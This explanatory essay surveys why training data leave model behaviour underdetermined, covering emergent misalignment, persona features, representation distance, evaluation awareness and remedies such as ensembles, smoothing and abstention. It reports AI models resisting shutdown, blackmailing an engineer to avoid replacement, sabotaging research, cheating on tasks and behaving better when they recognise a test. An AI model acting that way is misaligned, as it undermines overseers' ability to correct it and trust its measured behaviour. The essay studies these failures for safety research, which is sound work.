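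Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen data sets of this kind. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for them. The program generates ordinary-looking sets of about 150 questions and answers, trains a small model on each, and keeps those that produce a chosen behavior that other language models fail to predict from the data. The search found 6,575 data sets for eight behaviors, including resisting shutdown and recommending self-harm. Many had the same effect on larger models and on models from other developers.

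Ye and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to predict the side effects of 64 data sets. They were right in 63 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and a leading language model was right in 86 percent. People would probably do better on a typical training set, because the search favors data with surprising effects. But such data also occur by accident. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills data set that was used to train Claude Opus 4.7 and unexpectedly made it more dishonest.

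### Narrow and general solutions

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or about everything. Both behaviors fit the training data, so which one the model learns depends on inductive bias.

A small linear example shows how training can favor the general solution. Suppose a model's tendency to answer harmfully is w₁·m + w₂·a, where m is 1 for medical questions and 0 for others, and a is 3 for requests for advice and 0 otherwise. Both weights start at 0. Every training example is a request for medical advice, and training raises the tendency on these requests to 2.

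| Solution | w₁ | w₂ | w₁² + w₂² | Medical advice | Financial advice | Medical fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| General | 0 | 2/3 | 0.44 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Minimum-norm | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The narrow solution needs about nine times as much squared weight as the general one, because the model represents "asks for advice" more strongly than "medical". Minimum-norm training therefore ends up close to the general solution. Financial advice becomes almost as harmful as medical advice, while answers to factual questions about medicine hardly change. Adding good financial advice to the training data would force w₂ to 0 and leave only the narrow solution.

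Real models seem to have a similar tendency. Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared general and narrow solutions in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*. According to the summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they found that the general solution is much easier to reach, based on measures of efficiency and stability. This would help explain why varying the learning schedule did not produce a better-behaved model.

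Further training can remove most of the broad misalignment while leaving some of the narrow behavior. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and trained it further on correct health advice. After 35 training steps, only 0.5 percent of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Even after longer training on health advice, it was still more likely to write insecure code than a copy retrained on secure code.

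### The persona explanation

Wang and colleagues attribute the preference for the general solution to the characters a model learns to imitate. A model trained on large amounts of human writing learns to imitate many kinds of speakers, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice can make a malicious character more active, which raises the probability of the training answers. The more active character also changes the model's answers about money, politics and boredom.

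They looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity on the test questions had risen most after the harmful training. They then strengthened each one and kept the ten that gave the most control over misalignment. The most powerful, which they named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

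Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models, and strengthening a single one produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features that restore good behavior when strengthened, though many of them have little power to cause bad behavior.

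Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before the harmful training begins. Nadaf gave a model that had not had this training the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in the model's internal activity reflected how the prompt described the speaker. The differences for four unrelated subjects lay largely along the same few directions.

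When Nadaf blocked these directions throughout fine-tuning, the misalignment rate fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the untouched model raised its misalignment rate to as much as 45.4 percent. Because blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior, the result does not show that the bad behavior would have stayed narrow without the persona. The result also comes from a single model.

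### The distance explanation

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization, in which the model's behavior changes most on the prompts most similar to the training data. To measure similarity, they use each prompt's internal representation, which is the list of numbers it produces in a middle layer of the model before the harmful training. They average the representations of all the training prompts and define a new prompt's distance as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between its representation and that average.

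Li and colleagues tested this in 12 settings, each combining a model with a harmful data set. They took 2,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and kept the 822 that a model instructed to be evil could answer harmfully. After training each model, they had another language model score its answers from 0 to 100 for "evilness". They then sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of at most 20, and compared each group's average score with its distance.

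The mean rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that a more distant group always scored lower. For the same models before the harmful training, it was −0.07, so the pattern came from the training rather than from a tendency of some prompts to elicit harmful answers from any model.

Averaging over groups makes the relation look much stronger than it is for single prompts. Suppose a prompt's score depends linearly on its distance, with independent random variation added. Averaging 20 prompts divides the variance of the random part by 20, so a correlation of −0.23 across individual prompts is enough to produce −0.73 across groups. Distance would then explain about 5 percent of the variation between individual prompts. Li and colleagues also report the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, though many other layers show the same pattern.

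*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* provides separate evidence that the original model contains information about individual prompts. It used representations from before the harmful training to predict scores after it, and explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation between questions. Its predictor used 150 measurements per prompt instead of one distance, and the researchers had to fit it to scores from the misaligned models.

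### What counts as close

The distance between training data and test questions depends on the form of a text as well as its subject. Li and colleagues rewrote the bad medical advice and the unpopular tastes as programming tasks whose answers contained the same claims in code, and they rewrote the insecure code as conversational advice. With the content held constant, the code format caused an average of 52.5 percent less misalignment than the advice format. Most test questions are conversational, so conversational training data are closer to them.

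To compare how different data sets change a model internally, the researchers also calculated a "misalignment direction" for each trained model from differences in its internal activity. They compared these directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Model family | Data sets compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
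| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

By this measure, dangerous medical advice is more similar to text expressing a fondness for bad recorder music than to the same advice written as code. A person sorting the data by topic or harmfulness would group the two versions of the medical advice together.

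Even the length of the training answers can matter. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, which made it misaligned, and then appeared to reverse the misalignment with 40 safe examples. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared.

### Where the explanations conflict

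Li and colleagues present their results as evidence against the persona explanation. They reason that if harmful training simply switched the model to an evil character, its answers should resemble those of a model told to be evil. They compared four models trained on insecure code with the original models, which were either instructed to be evil or given eight examples of evil answers. On the unfiltered 2,000 prompts, the correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.75 for the trained models, −0.08 for the original models with the instruction, and +0.43 for the original models with the examples.

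The average for the evil instruction combines very different results. The correlation was −0.66 for Olmo, almost the same as after harmful training, and +0.69 for Gemma. A character produced by training may also behave differently from one produced by a prompt. Training could make the toxic-persona feature more active on prompts close to the training data and less active on prompts far from it. If so, both explanations would be right.

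Another result suggests that misaligned models do not all share a single evil character. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 percent of the time. Removing that model's own misalignment direction cut the rate to 1.3 percent, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3 percent. Wang and colleagues had already found that different data sets activate different mixtures of features, and that models trained on code talk more about control, while those trained on bad advice more often give harmful recommendations.

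The persona explanation has stronger causal evidence, because researchers changed the features directly and the behavior changed as a result. It also accounts for the content of the answers, whereas the distance explanation doesn't show why training on insecure code leads to talk of enslaving humans rather than careless spelling. The distance explanation is more informative about which prompts will be affected, and an engineer can calculate the distances before training.

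### From a ranking to a bound

Distance in representation space helps in choosing test prompts, though it may not give the Lipschitz bounds what they lacked for text, a distance that reflects how a model generalizes. An engineer who can check only 500 of 10,000 typical requests after fine-tuning can start with those closest to the training data, where harmful answers are likely to be most common.

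The distance that Li and colleagues use is not enough for a guarantee, for two reasons. First, it is the distance to the center of all the training examples, while the earlier bounds use the distance to the nearest one. If two training prompts have representations of equal length pointing 60 degrees to either side of a new prompt's, their average points in the same direction as the new prompt's, so the distance is zero even though neither example is near it. Second, the proof of the bounds needs the triangle inequality, which says that the distance between two points is never more than the total distance through a third, and cosine distance violates it. Two directions 90 degrees apart have a cosine distance of 1, but each is only 0.29 from the direction halfway between them, for a total of less than 0.6. Using the angle itself fixes the second problem without changing how the distances rank.

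The engineer would still need a limit on how fast harmfulness can change with distance, which a correlation cannot provide. Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of each of Betley's eight questions, leaving the meaning unchanged. The average spread in evilness scores between versions of a question was still 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. Distance hardly predicted which versions would get more evil answers, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12. For paraphrases, the correlations ranged from −0.23 to +0.07.

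A direction fitted to the trained models' scores on the 822 prompts did better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75 across both kinds of change. But finding that direction requires training the model and scoring its answers, so engineers cannot use it to predict changes before training. Even a perfect ranking of groups would not show how harmful each answer is. A distant group of 20 prompts with an average score of 5 could contain 19 harmless answers and one with a score of 100, so an engineer should test some distant prompts too.

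## Ways to settle what the data leave open

When the training data allow several behaviors on a kind of input, an engineer can add examples that rule some of them out, or train several models and have a person decide the cases where they disagree. The engineer can also limit how fast the model's output changes as its input changes, have the model decline unfamiliar inputs, or try to predict its behavior from its internals. Each method removes a different part of the ambiguity, and each can fail without lowering held-out accuracy.

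### Varying what training held constant

If a feature had the same value in every training example, the simplest remedy is to add correctly labeled examples with other values. In the red-pixel example, one picture of a cat with a yellow pixel, labeled "cat", rules out the XOR rule. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

*Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay by a former researcher on neural-network models of the brain, compares the problem to recognizing forks. If the training pictures show forks with three, four and five tines, a fork with six may resemble them in material, shape and viewing angle but still fall outside the data in its number of tines. The essay recommends thinking about how the network should classify such edge cases, adding them to the training set, and varying irrelevant details such as the background.

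For AI systems, the essay proposes generating scenarios that involve important decisions. In one, a user argues convincingly that the model must copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the model could influence people to run the world in ways that nearly everyone would prefer. Someone has to decide what the model should do in each case, and people may disagree.

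Coverage also requires a lot of data. Twenty yes-or-no features that training held constant have about a million combinations. Varying them one at a time takes only 20 sets of examples, but it leaves their interactions undetermined, as with the additive functions discussed earlier.

The essay warns that some added training could amount to lying to the model. Suppose developers train a system to seek power ruthlessly and to reason well, then finally train it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant who would never seek power. Such a system might later decide that this conclusion was a mistake. The essay offers no experiment to test this and leaves open whether training a model to reason about its goals would help or give false confidence.

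### Training on principles and reasons

Developers cannot list every situation, so they want training in a few situations to carry over to the rest. Three reports from 2026 tested whether it does in language models.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The model worked on its own in these scenarios and could use tools, such as sending email, but nearly all of its safety training had consisted of chats without tools. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to the training chats and varied the instructions, the model improved somewhat faster on the scenarios, even though the tools were never useful in the chats.

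They also compared several sets of additional training examples. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after training on each set, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
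| The same kind, with the model explaining its ethical reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| More of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples differ most from the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. They worked as well as a dataset 28 times as large that resembled the test, and the model trained on them also did best on a broader automated assessment. Training on scenarios similar to the test can lower the rate of misbehavior measured there without making the model much safer elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from that training.

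The subject of the advice was not enough by itself to prevent misbehavior. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped a step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent. They caution that a model with no misbehavior on a finite set of tests may still take harmful actions elsewhere. They also say these methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating.

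The reasons given for a preference can affect how a model generalizes it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a small language model on the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences fit both a general liking for affordable things and a general liking for American things. Before this fine-tuning, one copy was trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by American values. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transportation, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

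The cheese statements fitted both values equally well throughout. The documents changed the model's inductive bias, and therefore which value it learned from the cheese statements.

The researchers then tested the method on scenarios in which a model discovers that its company may replace it. Misbehavior fell from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it to 48 and 14 percent. The advantage of including the documents can disappear with enough fine-tuning data. In the second model, 80,000 examples with reasoning brought the rate close to zero with or without the documents.

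Li, Wichers and colleagues also compared kinds of principles. Models that had learned only a list of rules sometimes reinterpreted those rules to justify harmful actions. One model did so in 20 percent of cases. Explaining the reason for each rule reduced this to 2 percent, while adding more detailed rules of the same total length reduced it to 12 percent.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, tested whether good behavior spreads from one subject to others, as bad behavior does in emergent misalignment. They replaced 5 percent of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 other tests, and significantly worse on three, than a model trained for as long on the usual data.

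In a stricter version, all the added conversations concerned health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On a test of cheating in impossible programming tasks, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where 1 means no cheating. To find out whether the new conversations or the new rewards caused the improvement, the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded ordinary helpfulness. That model did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they checked. Adding unfamiliar situations to training therefore does little if the rewards do not distinguish the wanted behavior from the alternatives.

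These results are encouraging evidence of transfer, but they are averages over tests the companies chose. The three significant declines show that engineers have to look for side effects even when most scores rise.

### When training teaches a model to recognize tests

Every scenario in such training is invented, so the training also never varies whether a situation is real. A model could therefore learn to behave well only when a situation looks invented.

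A reader of the essay on broader training objected that Anthropic seemed to have already tried the proposal with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model had become more aware of being tested. Kutasov and colleagues confirm that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released Claude models whose training included scenarios built like the tests. Both models often wrote during those tests that they seemed to be under evaluation. Anthropic therefore did not trust Haiku 4.5's results on these tests to represent its behavior in real situations, and did not publish them in full.

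Researchers searched Sonnet 4.5 for internal features that had become more active during alignment training. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, many of these features were associated with fake or suspicious content, fiction and similar signs of a test. Transformer's news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that suppressing such features made the model mention tests much less often and, in some cases, misbehave more. Even then, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

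Some of Sonnet 4.5's good behavior in the tests therefore depended on recognizing that they were tests. To show that the added scenarios caused this recognition, researchers would have to compare the model with a copy trained without those scenarios. The objection is weaker against the advice data, which look like ordinary conversations.

An engineer can check for this failure by suppressing the features and repeating the test, or by making the test harder to recognize. Researchers have built simulated coding tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and two other models could barely distinguish from real use.

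### Training models to disagree

Retraining with new random seeds often produces the same solution. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) instead train several models together and penalize them for relying on the same features.

The penalty uses each model's input gradient, which lists how much the output changes with each part of the input. For two models with gradients g₁ and g₂ at a training example, it is proportional to

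cos²(g₁, g₂) = (g₁·g₂)²/(|g₁|²·|g₂|²).

The penalty is 1 if the gradients point in the same or opposite directions and 0 if they are perpendicular. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example. The models f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = x₂ then fit the training labels equally well, and their gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular. Training with the penalty can therefore find both models, which give different outputs on any input where x₁ and x₂ differ.

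Two models with perpendicular gradients can still agree on every realistic input. For example, if a third coordinate x₃ is 0 in all realistic inputs, the models x₁ + x₃ and x₁ − x₃ have perpendicular gradients but both output x₁ on those inputs. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty for responding to changes that do not occur in natural data. They estimate which changes do occur from unlabeled examples, preferably including the new kind of input.

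They tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four pictures indicated the correct label, but in each of four tests only one did. The table gives the accuracy of the best model on each test, where guessing gives 50 percent.

| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
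| Ordinary | 99.8% | 50.0% | about 50% | 50.0% |
| 1,024 models, first penalty only | 99.5% | 58.1% | 66.8% | 63.0% |
| 8 models, both penalties, then fine-tuning | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% |
| On data like the test's | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% |

Models trained the ordinary way used only a few pixels of the digit. Eight models trained with both penalties found all four rules and came close to the accuracy possible with the right data.

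The models were tested on microscope images of possible tumors from hospitals that were not in the training data. Ordinary training reached 68.4 percent accuracy. The best model from the new method reached 81.6 percent, and combining features from several models raised this to 82.5 percent. Accuracy on new images from the training hospitals did not predict which model would do well at other hospitals, and the best model for one group of new hospitals was usually not the best for another.

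These results assume that someone picks the right model, which cannot be done using the training data alone. A few labels from outside that data may be enough to pick it. When the researchers set aside 1 percent of the images from the test hospitals, fewer than 1,000, the models' accuracy on them had a correlation of 0.9987 with their accuracy on the rest.

Labels are most informative where the models disagree. If each correct label rules out half of the remaining models, three labels are enough to single out one of eight. Sometimes no fact settles the right label, and the designers have to decide it. In the maze with the yellow line, if two models disagreed about the red line and the yellow gem, the designers would at least learn that they have to choose between shape and color.

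Memory use grows in proportion to the number of models, though training them in parallel saves time. The approach can also fail if none of the models has learned the right rule. An engineer can detect this when every model gets some of the new labels wrong. But the models may all make the same error on an input, and because they agree, nothing will prompt anyone to label that input.

### Limiting how fast the output can change

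An engineer can enforce a Lipschitz bound during training instead of measuring one afterwards. After each training step, the engineer computes the largest factor by which each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs, and divides the layer's weights by that factor if it exceeds 1. A layer that multiplies one coordinate by 3 and another by 0.6 would then multiply them by 1 and 0.2. A network that is a simple chain of such layers with ReLU units between them has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, however deep it is.

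Limiting how fast a network's output can change with its input rules out abrupt changes close to the data but does not determine the output far from them. It also makes the network less flexible. With a limit of 1, if two examples with different labels are 0.5 apart, their scores can differ by at most 0.5, and a network that needs steeper changes to fit its data will do worse. The tightly bounded language model that Newhouse and colleagues trained shows how much performance can suffer.

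Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without restricting the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard analysis in 2019. To classify an input, one makes many copies of it, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of each copy, runs the network on the noisy copies, and returns the most frequent label.

Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading label, and pB the probability of the next most likely one. The smoothed label cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

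(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. To see why, suppose someone moves the input by a distance r. For a given pA, the network that loses the leading label fastest is one that gives this label on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. The probability of the label then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ). In the worst case, the rival's probability rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). Setting the two equal and solving for r gives the formula.

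With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326, so the radius is 0.25·4.652, or about 1.16. This is small for a photograph. Brightening all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 color photograph by one step on the 256-shade scale moves the picture by √150,528/255, or about 1.5, which is outside the guaranteed radius. A new camera, a different country or higher stakes can change an input far more than the guarantee allows.

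Extending the radius is difficult. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph. Even if every copy gets the same label, the engineer can be 99.9 percent confident only that pA is above 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. Doubling this limit without adding noise would take about 500 trillion copies. Adding noise increases the radius but hides more of the picture. On ImageNet, their method guaranteed a correct label within a radius of 0.5 for 49 percent of the test photographs. For the rest, the vote was either wrong or not decisive enough. The engineer can at least tell when it was not decisive enough.

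### Abstaining and asking for help

Some ambiguities call for a decision that nobody has made. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on a counter that held only mugs and ingredients. If a vase is now in the way, the training data do not show whether breaking it would be good, bad or harmless. The robot does not have to know the answer in advance if it can stop and ask a person, but it must recognize that the situation is unfamiliar and do nothing harmful while it waits.

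Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell proved in 2025 that, under certain conditions, an agent can avoid catastrophic errors by asking a mentor for help. Over time, its performance approaches the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks falls toward zero. The result describes the long run, so the agent may need a lot of help at first. It can also inherit the mentor's mistakes.

Recognizing unfamiliar situations has been harder in practice. In 2024, Tu Trinh and colleagues let CoinRun and maze agents ask for help. Sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did not identify the levels where the agents pursued the wrong goal. A simple rule that had agents ask for help after spending a long time on a level without solving it did better. A CoinRun level with a moved coin contains only familiar objects, which may explain why the detectors missed it. The time limit works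 because a lost agent keeps wandering, but it would not stop an agent that causes harm before the limit is reached, such as by deleting the wrong file.

Language models can also stop when they are unsure. Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri and colleagues added an instruction telling agents to quit if they could not rule out negative consequences. On scales from 0 to 3, safety rose by 0.4 points and helpfulness fell by 0.03. A model's stated probabilities can also help decide when it should stop, although chatbot training makes them inaccurate. Answers to multiple-choice questions are still more likely to be correct when the model gives them higher probabilities, so an engineer can use tests to set a threshold below which the model declines to answer. That threshold may not suit new kinds of question.

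False alarms are the main drawback of a detector when dangerous inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of a million requests are dangerously unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. It flags 90 of these and about 10,000 ordinary requests. At two minutes each, people would spend about 336 hours checking the flagged requests, and the ten missed requests would get ordinary answers without warning. Engineers have to check a sample of unflagged requests to find such misses. An agent pursuing the wrong goal may also fail to request guidance, because nothing is unclear under that goal.

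### Studying the trained model

After training, a model's parameters determine its output on every input, so the remaining uncertainty comes from not having worked out what those outputs are. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to estimate a model's failure rate without waiting for random tests to find failures.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which an output is catastrophic only when three conditions hold. Each condition has a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it directly would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs, but estimating the three separate probabilities would take about three million.

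The answer depends heavily on the analysis being right. If all three conditions follow from a single cause, such as the model detecting that nobody is monitoring it, the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times higher than calculated. Three million tests of the separate conditions might not reveal this.

ARC requires its methods to work by deduction from the network's structure. Suppose an incomplete explanation implies that the average output is 0, but the method runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would estimate an average of 1, on the assumption that the other inputs are similar. ARC's method should return 100/2ⁿ, because there is no known structural reason for the other outputs to be 1 as well. ARC believes that if the output is always 1, there is a short explanation for this, and the method could use it to give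 the right answer.

Under ARC's matching sampling principle, such a method should be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computing. With the computing needed for 10,000 runs, its typical error should be at most 1 percent of the standard deviation of the outputs. For trained networks, which have more structure, ARC hopes to do much better than sampling.

By late 2025, ARC believed it had met the standard for networks with random weights. It had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. Large language models are far more complicated. Such an estimate also applies to a stated distribution of inputs, so someone still has to describe the situations that matter and recognize a catastrophic output.

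Other researchers study which of several solutions training will reach. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that two networks can perform equally well in training but compute their answers differently, and therefore behave differently on other inputs. They use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that measures the complexity of a solution by its local learning coefficient, λ. A solution has a low coefficient if many nearby parameter settings work almost as well.

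Suppose a simple solution has an average loss that is higher by a than that of a complex one, and a coefficient that is lower by b. After n examples, Bayesian inference favors the simple solution by log-odds of roughly

b·ln n − a·n.

If a = 0.001 and b = 10, the simple solution is favored until n reaches about 117,000, even though the complex one fits better. If the two fit equally well, a is 0, and more data strengthen the preference for the simple one. In that case, with b = 1 and a million examples, the odds are about a million to one in favor of the simple solution.

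Training could therefore produce a simple shortcut instead of the complex solution the developers intended, even when the data distinguish the two. The formula describes Bayesian inference, though, and ordinary training may behave differently. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments in which small transformers first approached a simpler solution and later moved to a more complex one, as the formula would suggest. But in those experiments the simpler solution generalized, while the complex one had memorized its training tasks.

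They also answer the objection that trial and error has been enough so far. Engineers built early steam engines without a theory of heat, but higher pressures led to fatal accidents, and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. The comparison supports looking for a theory but does not show that one can be found for large networks. The researchers accept that it may be impossible to understand these networks well enough to make them safe.

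Researchers can estimate the local learning coefficient of a trained network. If two models have the same loss but different coefficients, this suggests that their internal structures differ, a difference that comparing test scores would not reveal. The coefficients do not show on which inputs the models will disagree or which model is right, so an engineer still has to find those inputs and decide what the answer should be.
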